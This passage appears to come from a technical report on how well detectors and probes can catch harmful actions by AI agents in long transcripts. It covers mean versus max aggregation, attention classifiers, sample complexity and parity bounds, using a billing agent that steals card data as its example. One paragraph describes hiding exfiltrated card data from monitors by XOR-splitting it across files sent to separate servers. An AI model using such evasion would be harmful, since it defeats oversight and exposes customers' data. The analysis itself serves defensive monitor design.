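The aggregation rule matters more as outputs get longer. If a transcript contains one harmful command among 200,000 tokens, a detector that averages the token scores will almost always miss it, while one that takes the maximum has a fair chance of finding it. If the whole transcript is slightly slanted, averaging works well and taking the maximum hardly works at all. A simple statistical model shows how large these effects are.

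### The sparse-token model

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a classifier that must distinguish pure noise from noise with a weak signal. Each text has L tokens (from here on, L is the text's length, not the training loss), and each token is a list of d numbers, like the activations that a probe reads. In a harmless text, these numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A harmful text has the same noise, but R of its tokens also have a signal θξ added, where ξ is a fixed list of d numbers scaled to length 1 and θ is the signal's strength. The positions of the R tokens vary from text to text, and no position is much more likely than the others, so the classifier can't learn in advance which positions will contain the signal.

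Suppose for now that the classifier is given ξ. It can then score each token as a linear probe does, using the entries of ξ as its weights. The scores have variance 1, with mean 0 for ordinary tokens and mean θ for signal tokens. θ therefore measures the signal's strength in standard deviations of the noise. At θ = 5, an average signal token scores higher than all but about one in 3.5 million ordinary tokens.

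### Why averaging dilutes the signal

The mean of L independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√L, and R signal tokens raise the mean by θR/L. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the size of the shift relative to the noise:

(θR/L) / (1/√L) = θR/√L

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this ratio determines the lowest error a linear classifier on the mean can achieve. If the ratio grows without limit as texts get longer, this error falls to zero. If the ratio shrinks to zero, the classifier does no better than one that always gives the more common label. If the ratio stays at 2 and there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the error settles at about 16%.

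When the number of signal tokens is fixed, the signal has to strengthen in proportion to √L, so a text 100 times longer needs a signal ten times stronger. A linear classifier with a separate weight for every position has the same problem, because those weights don't help when the signal can be anywhere.

### Why attention can do better

The paper's attention classifier is a version of the attention-weighted mean described earlier, with the same learned weights, exp(q·xₜ). It averages the tokens, then applies a linear classifier with weights w and a cut-off to the average.

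If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the classifier computes the plain mean. If q points in the direction of ξ, tokens with higher scores get more weight. As the norm of q grows, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all of the weight and the classifier approaches the maximum rule. Whether it succeeds then depends on whether a signal token scores higher than every noise token.

The highest noise score rises slowly with length. The chance that one noise score exceeds c falls roughly as exp(−c²/2), so about L·exp(−c²/2) of the L scores exceed c. This number drops to one at c = √(2 log L), where log is the natural logarithm, and the highest noise score in a long text is close to that value. If θ exceeds √(2 log L) by any fixed proportion, a cut-off halfway between the two separates harmful from harmless texts almost perfectly when the text is long enough. For the billing transcript,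 √(2 log L) is about 4.9, while √L is about 447.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for fixed R as L grows without limit. Its proof picks one good setting of q, w and the cut-off, but does not show that attention must fail on weaker signals. Another result suggests there is little room for improvement, though. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) describes a theorem by Ingster about a closely related problem, in which a few of p noisy measurements have a non-zero mean. Below a certain signal strength, every possible test does no better than guessing as p grows. This threshold approaches √(2 log p) as the signals become very rare.

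The attention result depends on tokens competing for weight. Softmax divides each token's weight by the total, so a high-scoring token takes weight away from the rest. Barnfield and colleagues also consider a classifier in which each token's weight depends only on its own score, through a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1. This classifier again needs a strength of order √L for near-perfect classification, because ordinary tokens keep some weight and their noise accumulates. The proof does not cover curves whose cut-off rises with the length of the text.

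### Longer texts need higher thresholds

To see the effect of length, suppose the noise is independent with unit variance, the detector knows the signal direction, and the developer allows a false-positive rate of 1%. For the maximum rule, the threshold c must satisfy Φ(c)^L = 0.99, where Φ(c) is the probability that one noise score is below c. Each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold must rise with length to keep each token's chance at about 0.01/L.

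The table shows results for one signal token with θ = 5. The maximum rule's recall counts only flags caused by the signal token, which happen with probability 1 − Φ(c − 5). The mean rule's recall is Φ(5/√L − 2.33), because the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

| Tokens | Threshold for the maximum | Recall, maximum rule | Recall, mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
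| 100 | 3.72 | 90% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 60% | 1% |
| 200,000 | 5.33 | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.61 | 27% | 1% |

A detector that flagged texts at random would have a recall of 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The mean rule's recall falls to that level by 10,000 tokens. The maximum rule's recall declines much more slowly, but the rule still misses most thefts of this strength in a transcript as long as the billing agent's.

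Leaving the threshold unchanged for longer texts would be worse. A detector with a threshold of 3.72, set on texts of 100 tokens, would flag 63% of harmless texts of 10,000 tokens and nearly all harmless texts of 200,000 tokens.

To keep recall at 90%, the maximum rule needs a signal strength of 5.0 at 100 tokens, 6.0 at 10,000 and 6.9 at a million. The mean rule needs 36, 361 and 3,608 at the same lengths.

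These figures also show the limits of a theorem about infinitely long texts. The theorem guarantees good results only if the signal strength exceeds √(2 log L) by at least a fixed percentage as the text grows. At 200,000 tokens, a strength of 5 is slightly above √(2 log L), yet recall is only 37%.

### Many weak signs

For a cumulative property, suppose every token's score shifts by 0.05, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. This shift is too small to detect from any single token. But because every token shifts, R equals L, so the ratio θR/√L becomes θ√L, which grows with length.

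| Tokens | Recall, mean rule | Recall, maximum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 1.3% |
| 200,000 | nearly 100% | 1.3% |

The mean rule benefits because the sum of the shifts grows in proportion to L, while the noise in the sum grows only in proportion to √L. Under the maximum rule, the shifts raise the highest score by 0.05, which barely changes the chance of passing the threshold.

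At a 1% false-positive rate, the mean rule needs about 13/θ² tokens to reach 90% recall, where θ is the shift. A shift of 0.05 therefore requires about 5,200 tokens, and halving the shift quadruples the length needed.

Extra length helps only if it contains more of the evidence. Suppose the billing agent's slanted report takes up 20,000 tokens, each shifted by 0.05, and the other 180,000 tokens of the transcript are ordinary commands and source code. A detector that averages over the report alone would catch the slant almost every time, but one that averages over the whole transcript would catch it only 46% of the time. So evidence that accumulates within one document can still be diluted by the rest of the transcript.

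### Between one token and all of them

Much real harm lies between these extremes. For example, the command that copies the card numbers is about 40 tokens long, and each token might be only mildly suspicious, with θ = 1. In a 200,000-token output, at a 1% false-positive rate, the maximum rule and the mean rule each have a recall of about 1%.

The maximum of rolling means does far better. Averaging 40 consecutive scores reduces the noise by a factor of √40, so a window that exactly covers the command scores, on average, 6.3 standard deviations above the usual level. With a threshold of 5.33 standard deviations, the false-positive rate over all the windows is at most 1% and recall is at least 84%. The rolling mean works because the command's tokens are next to each other, a fact the maximum rule does not use.

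The same 40 tokens would be almost impossible to detect if they were scattered at random. Taken at face value, Ingster's formula implies that no test should do much better than guessing when 40 signals among 200,000 measurements have a strength below about 2.2.

Arias-Castro and colleagues compare several tests for scattered signals of equal strength, which may push a measurement either up or down. Their results hold when the number of measurements, p, is very large, so they are a rough guide for 200,000 tokens. Summing the squared scores is close to the best possible test when there are more than about √p signals (447 here), and taking the maximum score is close to the best when there are fewer than about p^(1/4) (21 here). In between, a method called higher criticism can do better than both. It counts how many scores exceed each possible level, compares the count with what noise alone would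 produce, and uses the level with the largest excess relative to chance.

Squaring gives large scores more weight, so the sum of squares can detect a single signal with a strength of about p^(1/4), while the mean needs about √p. But squaring also discards the direction of each shift. For the slant of 0.05 on all 200,000 tokens, the sum of squares would have a recall of about 6%, while the mean would catch nearly every case. If a developer knows which way the weak signs point, adding the scores without squaring them works much better.

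However, harmful tokens are unlikely to be equally suspicious, and variation in strength favours the maximum. In *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, Li and Fithian (2020) let signal strengths vary at random. They prove that the maximum reaches the best possible detection limit for weak, sparse signals, as long as very strong signals are at least as common as under a normal distribution. When very strong signals are much more common than that, a modified version of higher criticism can have very low power. This gives a developer looking for scattered signs of harm some reason to prefer the simple maximum, since the most blatant sign may be enough to detect the harm.

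### How real scores may differ from the model's

The calculations depend heavily on the noise being normal and independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for token scores in real text.

Harmless texts contain some words that look alarming. If these produce extreme scores more often than a normal distribution would, the maximum rule needs a much higher threshold. Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values for the same variance. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would then be 6.0 at 100 tokens, 9.3 at 10,000 and 12.5 at a million. This rise of 6.5 is about three times the rise of 1.9 under normal noise.

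Dependence between tokens is a bigger problem for the mean rule. A text's subject or style can raise or lower all of its scores together, and averaging doesn't remove an error that every token shares. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the mean would never fall below 0.1. A shift of 0.05 would then give a recall of about 3% at 10,000 tokens instead of over 99%, and a longer text would hardly raise it. In the billing example, a report might sound warm about one provider because that provider really is better, and a longer report would be just as ambiguous.

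### Learning where to look from whole-text labels

The analysis so far assumes that the signal direction ξ is known, but in practice the detector has to learn it from examples, usually with only one label per text. Barnfield and colleagues also analyse this case, with text length fixed and the number of training texts growing in proportion to d, the number of entries per token.

All the weights start at zero, so the attention classifier is initially a plain mean. Training then takes two gradient steps. The first moves w towards the average difference between harmful and harmless texts, which contains a diluted copy of ξ. It leaves q at zero, because changing the attention has no effect on the loss while w is zero.

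On the second step, the update to q depends on how each text's tokens vary around that text's average. In harmful texts they vary more along ξ, because only some tokens contain the signal. With suitable settings, this extra variation turns q towards ξ. The researchers then freeze q and fully train w and the cut-off on a separate set of texts.

The paper compares q with ξ using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. As the number of training texts per entry grows, the absolute value of the similarity approaches 1, and the remaining gap is inversely proportional to that number. The similarity can have the wrong sign, in which case the classifier gives the least weight to the tokens that matter most. The paper gives a formula for predicting the sign from the training settings and shows how to avoid the wrong one. For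 instance, when harmful texts are in the minority and training uses the standard logistic loss, a large enough learning rate for the cut-off prevents the wrong sign.

Simulations with 1,000 entries per token agreed closely with the theory, and the trained attention classifier made fewer errors than either linear classifier. But attention did worse than the plain mean in some settings when q was poorly aligned with the signal.

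The simulated texts had at most ten tokens, far fewer than the billing transcript. The first gradient step relies on the diluted average, so the similarity between w and ξ after that step shrinks as 1/√L. With one signal token of strength 5, equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and as many training texts as there are entries per token, the paper's formula gives a similarity of 0.62 for texts of 10 tokens and about 0.006 for texts of 200,000. Early training on long texts may therefore give very little help to an attention classifier that could find the signal in principle.

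### How the number of labelled texts grows with length

The sparse-token model makes strong assumptions about the noise. Multiple-instance learning is a more general theory that doesn't make them. The training data consists of "bags" of items with one label per bag, and in the standard version a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. An early application was drug design, where a molecule can take several shapes and is active if any of them binds to the target, but the experiment doesn't reveal which one bound. A transcript is similarly a bag of tokens or passages, and a detector that uses the maximum rule flags it if any token's score passes the threshold.

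Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, calculate how much the VC dimension, and through it the sample complexity, increases as bags get longer. Suppose the single-token classifier comes from a family with VC dimension v, and no transcript has more than r tokens.

1. A set of m transcripts contains at most rm tokens.
2. A standard result called Sauer's lemma implies that the family can label those tokens in at most (erm/v)^v ways, where e is about 2.718.
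3. The token labels determine the transcript labels, so the family can label the m transcripts in at most that many ways too.
4. Labelling the transcripts in every possible way would take 2^m labellings. This number grows much faster with m than the limit in step 2, so m can't be very large.

Solving for the largest possible m shows that the VC dimension for whole transcripts is at most the larger of 16 and 2v·log₂(2er). This bound grows only logarithmically with transcript length. The argument works for any fixed rule that turns token labels into a transcript label, as long as the learner knows the rule in advance. The tokens in a transcript can depend on each other in any way.

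For linear classifiers and the "at least one" rule, Sabato and Tishby prove a lower bound that also grows with the logarithm of length, so this growth is unavoidable. The table applies both bounds to a linear probe that uses 4,000 activations per token.

| Detector | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the mean activations, any length | 4,001 |
| Maximum of linear-probe scores, 100 tokens | 9,300 to 73,000 |
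| Maximum of linear-probe scores, 200,000 tokens | 24,000 to 160,000 |
| Separate weight for every activation at every position, 200,000 tokens | about 800 million |

Making the text 2,000 times longer raises the upper bound for the maximum rule by a factor of only 2.2. Under the earlier formula for a family that contains a perfect classifier, a VC dimension of 160,000 and an error of 1% correspond to about 16 million transcripts, compared with 400,000 for the probe on mean activations. These are again worst-case figures without constant factors. One bound in the paper includes its constants and depends on the average length of the texts instead of the maximum. Under that bound, guaranteeing that the error on new transcripts is within about ten percentage points of the training error would take nearly seven billion transcripts averaging 200,000 tokens. The theory is therefore more useful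 for predicting how the number of transcripts needed grows with length than for deciding how large a dataset should be.

Similar results hold for detectors that combine numerical scores. Sabato and Tishby cover rules ranging from the mean to the maximum, and for all of them the sample complexity grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of length.

The guarantee covers the label of the whole text but not the location of the harm. Sabato and Tishby give a counterexample in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative item. All the bags are then positive, so no number of labelled bags would reveal which items are which. Similarly, if the agent in the billing company's synthetic thefts always compresses the customer table before copying it, and never compresses anything in the harmless transcripts, a detector could learn to flag the compression command. It would label new transcripts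 from the same source perfectly but miss a theft that skipped that step. Labels for single tokens or sentences would help, even though the theory doesn't require them for classifying whole texts.

Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find the right classifier in a reasonable time. Sabato and Tishby describe a method that builds a bag classifier from an ordinary learning algorithm and whose running time is polynomial in the bag size. The ordinary algorithm must tolerate one-sided label errors, because labelling every token in a harmful transcript "harmful" produces many false positives and no false negatives. For some families of classifiers, no efficient learning algorithm exists under standard assumptions about computation. One example is the family that flags an item when each of its measurements falls within a set range, if the learner has to return a classifier of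 the same form.

### Attention over very long texts

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, prove a related result for attention. They limit the size of the weights and count the meaningfully different functions an attention layer can then represent. Under this limit, they show that the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

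Attention weights add up to 1, so if a small change in q alters every token's attention score by at most a small amount, the layer's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, however many tokens there are. Two layers that score tokens almost identically therefore give almost the same output on texts of any length. Edelman and colleagues also show that layers with limited weights can represent functions that depend on only a few positions in the text. They conclude that attention has a built-in preference for such functions, which a detector of localized harm needs.

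But the limit on the weights has to rise slowly as texts get longer. For one token to hold half of the total attention against 999 others that all have the same attention score, its score has to be higher than theirs by log(999), or about 6.9. Against 199,999 others, the difference has to be about 12.2.

Nothing in training on short texts would make a detector learn such large weights. Suppose it learns to give the token that reveals the theft 200 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that token gets 17% of the total weight. In a transcript of 200,000 tokens, it gets 0.1%, which dilutes the signal much as a plain mean would. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues avoids this dilution by taking a maximum, although its threshold may still have to rise with length.

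*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attention layer's output changes as a text grows while the layer's learned weights are fixed. "Token sample complexity" refers to the number of tokens in one text, not the number of labelled examples. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the output approaches a limit, and when attention is spread widely, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n tokens. The error shrinks more slowly when attention concentrates on a few tokens. In the extreme case, where one token takes all the weight, it shrinks only as 1/√(log n) for normally distributed tokens. Sharp attention therefore helps a detector find a single command but makes extra text less useful for detecting a faint slant.

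The team also fine-tuned a language model to classify scientific papers, then made each attention step use a random sample of the tokens instead of all tokens. A 25% sample recovered most of the model's accuracy, and doubling the sample added little, as one would expect if the evidence for a paper's subject is spread throughout its text. If the only evidence of a theft were a single token, an attention step that sampled a quarter of the transcript would miss it three times out of four.

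## Theory: properties that several passages determine together

The billing agent's payment to supplier B broke company policy only because of an approval 150,000 tokens earlier. To catch a joint property like this, a detector has to learn which passages to combine and how, and it can fail for three reasons. Its input may not contain the information that determines the label. The developer may have too few labelled examples to identify the right rule. Or there may be enough examples to identify the rule, but finding it would take more computation than anyone has. Collecting more examples helps in the second case and sometimes in the third, but not in the first.

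### When the text does not settle the label

Suppose managers sometimes approve payments by phone, and the transcript records the payment but not the call. An approved payment and an unapproved one then leave identical transcripts, so no detector can tell them apart.

The total variation distance measures how different two sources of text are. Let P(A) be the probability that a harmful text belongs to some set of texts A, and Q(A) the same probability for a harmless text. The distance is the largest gap between the two that any set can produce:

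TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible texts x. The distance is 0 if both sources have the same distribution over texts, and 1 if they have no text in common. Every detector with a fixed threshold flags some set A of texts. Its recall is P(A) and its false-positive rate is Q(A), so recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance. If the distance is 0, the two rates are equal and the detector does no better than flagging texts at random.

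A distance above 0 doesn't guarantee a useful detector. Suppose the agent makes a note of the call in 30% of approved cases and never in unapproved ones, and the transcripts are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.3, and a detector that flags every payment without a note has 100% recall and a 70% false-positive rate. If the developer allows a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the best possible recall is about 1.4%, because a missing note is only 1.4 times as common in harmful transcripts as in harmless ones.

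The distance also depends on how much of the transcript the detector reads. Suppose approvals name supplier A or supplier B equally often, payments go to A or B equally often, and a payment is a breach when the two names differ. The distance between breaches and proper payments is 1 given both names, but 0 given only the payment, because half of all breaches and half of all proper payments go to supplier B. A reader model that processes the transcript in separate stretches of 50,000 tokens therefore couldn't tell breaches from proper payments when the approval and the payment fall in different stretches.

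### Parity, where few examples suffice and the search is hopeless

The mismatch between the two names is the smallest case of a function called parity. Suppose n bits describe each transcript, each recording a yes-or-no fact. Only k of these bits matter, and the learner is not given their positions. The transcript counts as harmful if an odd number of those k bits are 1. In the standard version, the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any k − 1 of the relevant bits have exactly the same distribution in harmful and harmless transcripts. Only all k bits together carry information about whether a transcript is harmful.

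With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of positions, but very few examples are enough to identify the right one. A wrong set predicts the correct label for a random text half the time, so it fits m examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. After 85 noiseless examples, the expected number of wrong sets that fit them all is below 0.01, so the probability that only the right set fits is at least 99%.

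The obstacle is the search, because a computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about eight million years to check them all. The search is easy for small k. There are about 166 million sets of three positions among 1,000, and 34 examples are enough to identify the right one with the same confidence.

### What a learner can find out from averages

With parity, a method can't improve on trying every set by looking for partly correct guesses, because even a guess with nine of the ten positions right predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a guessed set is completely uncorrelated with the label unless it is exactly correct.

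Michael Kearns turned this observation into a limit on a family of learning methods. In his statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function of a text and its label and receives the function's average over all texts, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. A learner with real data can estimate the average to within τ from roughly 1/τ² examples.

Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the main lower bound, which Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst and colleagues proved in 1994. For a family of rules, let d be the largest number such that the family has d members whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value. A learner that uses statistical queries with tolerance τ then needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 of them to do noticeably better than chance.

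A short proof covers queries for the correlation between a function h and the true label. Because the d rules are nearly uncorrelated, h can correlate noticeably with only a few of them, at most 2d/(dτ² − 1). An answer of "no correlation" rules out only those few, so the learner has to keep querying until it has ruled out nearly all d.

All 2.6 × 10²³ parities in the example are uncorrelated with each other, so d is at least that large. With τ = 0.001, which requires about a million examples per query, each answer eliminates around two million candidates, so the learner needs at least 1.3 × 10¹⁷ queries. Greater precision would reduce the number of queries, a trade-off that *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes. But the bound becomes trivial only when τ falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹², which requires about 10²³ examples per query.

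The VC dimension does not measure this difficulty. According to Reyzin, the family of all parities on n bits has a VC dimension of n, while its d is 2ⁿ. The sample complexity formula therefore gives about the same number of training examples for parities on 1,000 bits as for a linear probe on 1,000 activations.

These bounds matter for detectors because gradient training works with averages. At each step, training computes how the loss would change with each weight, averaged over a batch of examples, and that average is a statistical query with some sampling error. It follows, according to Barak and colleagues, that with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any network design needs at least n^Ω(k) steps to learn a parity of k of the n input bits. The exponent grows at least in proportion to k.

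Papers sometimes express the limit as a number of examples instead. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) says that gradient training needs on the order of nᵏ samples, which makes sense if every step uses fresh ones. But the bound is on running time, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out, and 85 examples are still enough to identify the answer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of limited size need about n^(k−1) gradient steps and n^(k/2) examples. Ignoring constant factors, ten positions among 1,000 would require 10²⁷ steps and 10¹⁵ examples, while three would require a million steps and 32,000 examples.

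### Networks on small parity problems

Small cases are also learnable in experiments. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, although a few needed larger batches. The number of steps grew roughly as the theory predicts on these small problems, and faster than predicted on larger ones.

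In almost all cases the error stayed near 50% for most of training and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the network was improving all along. The weights on the relevant positions were slowly growing relative to the others, but this did not show up in the loss or the error. This suggests that a developer who abandons a detector because its validation error has been flat for days could be stopping too early. However, the error curve looks the same when the problem is too large.

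Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found a limit on the parities that small transformers could learn. The models learned a parity of 4 bits out of 40 from as few as 2,500 examples, and still learned it when up to a fifth of the labels in a larger training set were wrong. With 1,000 examples they memorised the training data and failed on new texts, although 24 noiseless examples are enough in principle. The researchers could not get good results on 5 bits out of 100, where there are 824 times as many possible sets of bits.

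### The exception: solving equations

A learner that looks at individual examples can avoid the statistical-query bound. A parity label is a sum of bits in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so each labelled example gives a linear equation in 1,000 unknowns. There is one unknown for each position, equal to 1 if the position matters and 0 if it doesn't. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, solves the system. With 1,007 random examples, the system has a single solution with probability above 99%, and finding it takes around a billion elementary operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The method needs about twelve times as many examples as the 85 above because it doesn't use the fact that only ten positions matter.

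It breaks down as soon as some labels are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculate how errors build up. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

At an error rate of 1%, a sum of ten labels is right 91% of the time. Elimination on 1,000 unknowns typically adds hundreds of equations together, and a sum of 500 labels is right 50.002% of the time. Blum and colleagues found a way to combine far fewer examples at a time, but their algorithm still needs 2^O(n/log n) examples and as much computing time, which is only slightly better than trying every parity on n bits. Most researchers believe that no efficient method exists, and the security of several encryption schemes depends on that assumption.

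Labels for long transcripts always contain some mistakes, whether people or language models produce them, so detector developers could not rely on Gaussian elimination even if a harm followed a parity rule exactly.

### How much real harms resemble parity

Most company policies are more like a conjunction, a rule that applies only when several conditions all hold, than a parity. The billing policy forbids a payment if it exceeds $1,000, goes to supplier B, and has no approval naming supplier B. If these conditions are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of a breach is 1/8. It rises to 1/4 if the payment exceeds $1,000 and is 0 otherwise. With a parity of three such bits, the probability stays at 1/2 whatever the value of any single bit.

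So each part of a conjunction gives the learner a clue, and the clue is stronger in the kind of training set that developers build. If half the training transcripts are breaches, the bit for a large payment is 1 in all the harmful transcripts and in 43% of the harmless ones. Even for a conjunction of ten bits, each of them would be 1 in every harmful transcript and in just under half of the harmless ones.

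A learner can use this by keeping only the bits that equal 1 in every harmful example. With 1,000 bits, ten of them relevant, there are as many candidate conjunctions as there were parities. Yet with 17 harmful examples, the learner would remove all the irrelevant bits with a probability above 99%, in one pass through the data. Real facts about transcripts aren't fair coin tosses. A bit that is nearly always 1, such as "the transcript contains a payment", would take many more examples to rule out, but the learner would still need only one pass through them.

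The parity bounds are therefore far too pessimistic for joint harms that involve a few ordinary facts. Bhattamishra and colleagues similarly note that language tasks are usually much less sensitive than parity to changes in single inputs. A mismatch between two supplier names is a true parity if both names are equally common, but it involves only two bits. A computer can check all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 positions almost instantly.

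A detector that uses only the first clue and flags every payment above $1,000 would be wrong three times out of four. The three bits also have to describe the same payment. Suppose the agent pays $4,800 to supplier A with an approval naming A, and later pays $400 to supplier B with no approval. The transcript contains a large payment, a payment to supplier B and an approval that doesn't name B, but no breach. A detector that adds up evidence from the whole transcript would flag it. Much of the difficulty lies in collecting the facts about each payment in one place, since the rule is simple to apply after that.

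Someone who wants to evade detection can also construct a parity. An agent could combine the card table bit by bit with a random string of the same length, writing 1 wherever the two differ, and send the result to one server and the random string to another. Each file alone is random noise, but anyone with both can recover the cards. If the agent splits the table across ten files in the same way, no nine of them are enough to learn anything about the cards. A detector looking for card data in the files would face the full parity problem. The developer would do better with a different rule, such as a ban on sending unexplained random-looking files to outside servers, which makes the harm a localized property again.

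### Average sensitivity

Average sensitivity measures this difference between parity and more ordinary rules. It is the number of bits in an input that would change the label if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. The table lists the average sensitivity of five rules on 1,000 fair bits, along with how much a single relevant bit reveals about the label.

| Label is positive if | Average sensitivity | Chance of a positive label when one relevant bit is 0 | When it is 1 |
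|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Three given bits are all 1 | 0.75 | 0% | 25% |
| More than half of all bits are 1 | about 25 | 47.5% | 50% |
| An odd number of ten given bits are 1 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| An odd number of all bits are 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The majority rule in the third row is a cumulative property. Its sensitivity grows as the square root of the length, because flipping a single bit changes the result only when the count is almost tied. Flipping any bit always changes the parity of the whole string.

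Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect this measure to training. An attention layer averages over its input, so flipping one bit among n usually changes the average by around 1/n. To compute the parity of all n bits, the network has to magnify that change enough to reverse the answer. Transformers can do this through layer normalization, which rescales each token's activations to a standard size, but this also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

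Their main theorem expresses this as a lower bound on how much the output changes, in mean square, when a tiny random shift is added to all the weights. For long inputs and a network whose width is more than twelve times its number of layers, the change is at least

(average sensitivity) / 2n

minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity over all bits, this ratio stays at 1/2 however long the input gets, and if the network's outputs are strictly yes or no, the factor of 2 disappears. The weights that compute parity are therefore an isolated spot in a steep landscape, where the slightest displacement ruins the result.

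Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Steepness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and two simpler functions it stayed orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. At 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly just as the steepness rose sharply. They acknowledge three limits of the theory. It describes very long inputs, it applies to transformers that read in both directions, while most language models read left to right, and it describes the shape of the loss landscape without proving what training will do in it.

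The theorem implies little about the billing agent's breach, because a rule with an average sensitivity of 0.75 over 200,000 positions gives a bound of only about two in a million. Even a parity of ten bits gives a bound close to zero in a long text, although the statistical-query results show that such a parity is very hard to find. Steepness is an obstacle when the label depends on a large share of the text. If the label instead depends on a few unknown positions and there are no partial clues, the obstacle is the size of the search.

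### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network may fail to learn a rule because no setting of its weights computes it, or because training doesn't reach a setting that does. For parity over all bits, the question of whether such a setting exists now has a nearly complete answer.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for every input length. Each attention head outputs a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits, and the final answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of simple polynomials in those sums. A known theorem limits the average sensitivity of such functions (the average number of bits whose individual flips change the answer) to about √n, up to powers of log n, whereas parity has average sensitivity n. The limit is nearly tight because one layer can compute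 majority, which has average sensitivity of about √n.

Earlier constructions showed that two layers are enough, but they relied on features that practical networks lack, such as position labels that change with the length of the text. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction with ordinary softmax attention, fixed position labels, and no layer normalization. It works whether attention runs in one direction or both.

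A single attention layer applied directly to the bits therefore cannot learn parity, however many examples it gets. This result doesn't carry over to attention probes, even though they resemble such a layer, because a probe reads activations from the middle of a language model. By that point, dozens of layers may already have combined the relevant passages into one number, and the probe would then need to find only that number.

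The four-layer construction doesn't make parity learnable either. The transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues had up to six layers and 30,000 examples, but struggled to fit the parity of all 40 bits even in training. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, learned it easily. They can compute it by flipping a single stored bit whenever a 1 arrives. When the parity covered only 4 of the 40 bits, the results were reversed, and the LSTMs memorised the training set but scored close to 50% on new examples.

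### Labels for the steps in between

The LSTM's advantage suggests breaking the problem into steps and teaching each step. In the earlier case of ten unknown positions among 1,000, each example could come with the running parity after the first relevant bit, after the first two, and so on up to ten. The first label equals a single bit, so there are 1,000 candidates for it. Each later label equals the previous one combined with one more bit, so it also has at most 1,000 candidates. The learner then has ten small searches with at most 10,000 candidates in total, instead of one search with 2.6 × 10²³. Twenty examples are enough to get all ten steps right with 99% probability.

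Language models can write such steps out as a chain of thought, the text a model produces between a question and its answer. Hahn and Rofin prove that when the model writes down a running result, the average sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit for inputs of any length. In their experiments the steepness also disappeared, even at lengths of around 300. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses a different approach and finds a similar contrast. It gives a favourable guarantee for learning full parity with a chain of thought and a much weaker one without.

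The benefit comes mainly from the labels on the intermediate steps, not from the extra text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compares several ways of training small four-layer transformers on parity. Models trained to write out the steps were perfect at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but dropped to chance when the researchers erased the steps at test time. Other models answered immediately but received the running parities as additional training targets, and 15 of 18 such runs solved the task. With the final answer as the only target, accuracy was 66% at 8 bits and 50% at greater lengths, and giving the model meaningless filler tokens in place of the steps made no difference.

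*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves results for a related method. When k grows in proportion to n and the only label is the final one, no iterative method using a number of examples and queries polynomial in n does better than chance. But a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task if training begins with the written steps and removes them in stages, so that the network learns to do them internally. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* trains on parities of increasing length, and at each phase adds the network's own internal state to the text for use in the next phase. On parities of selected bits, this worked substantially better than training on the same sequence of tasks without the added states.

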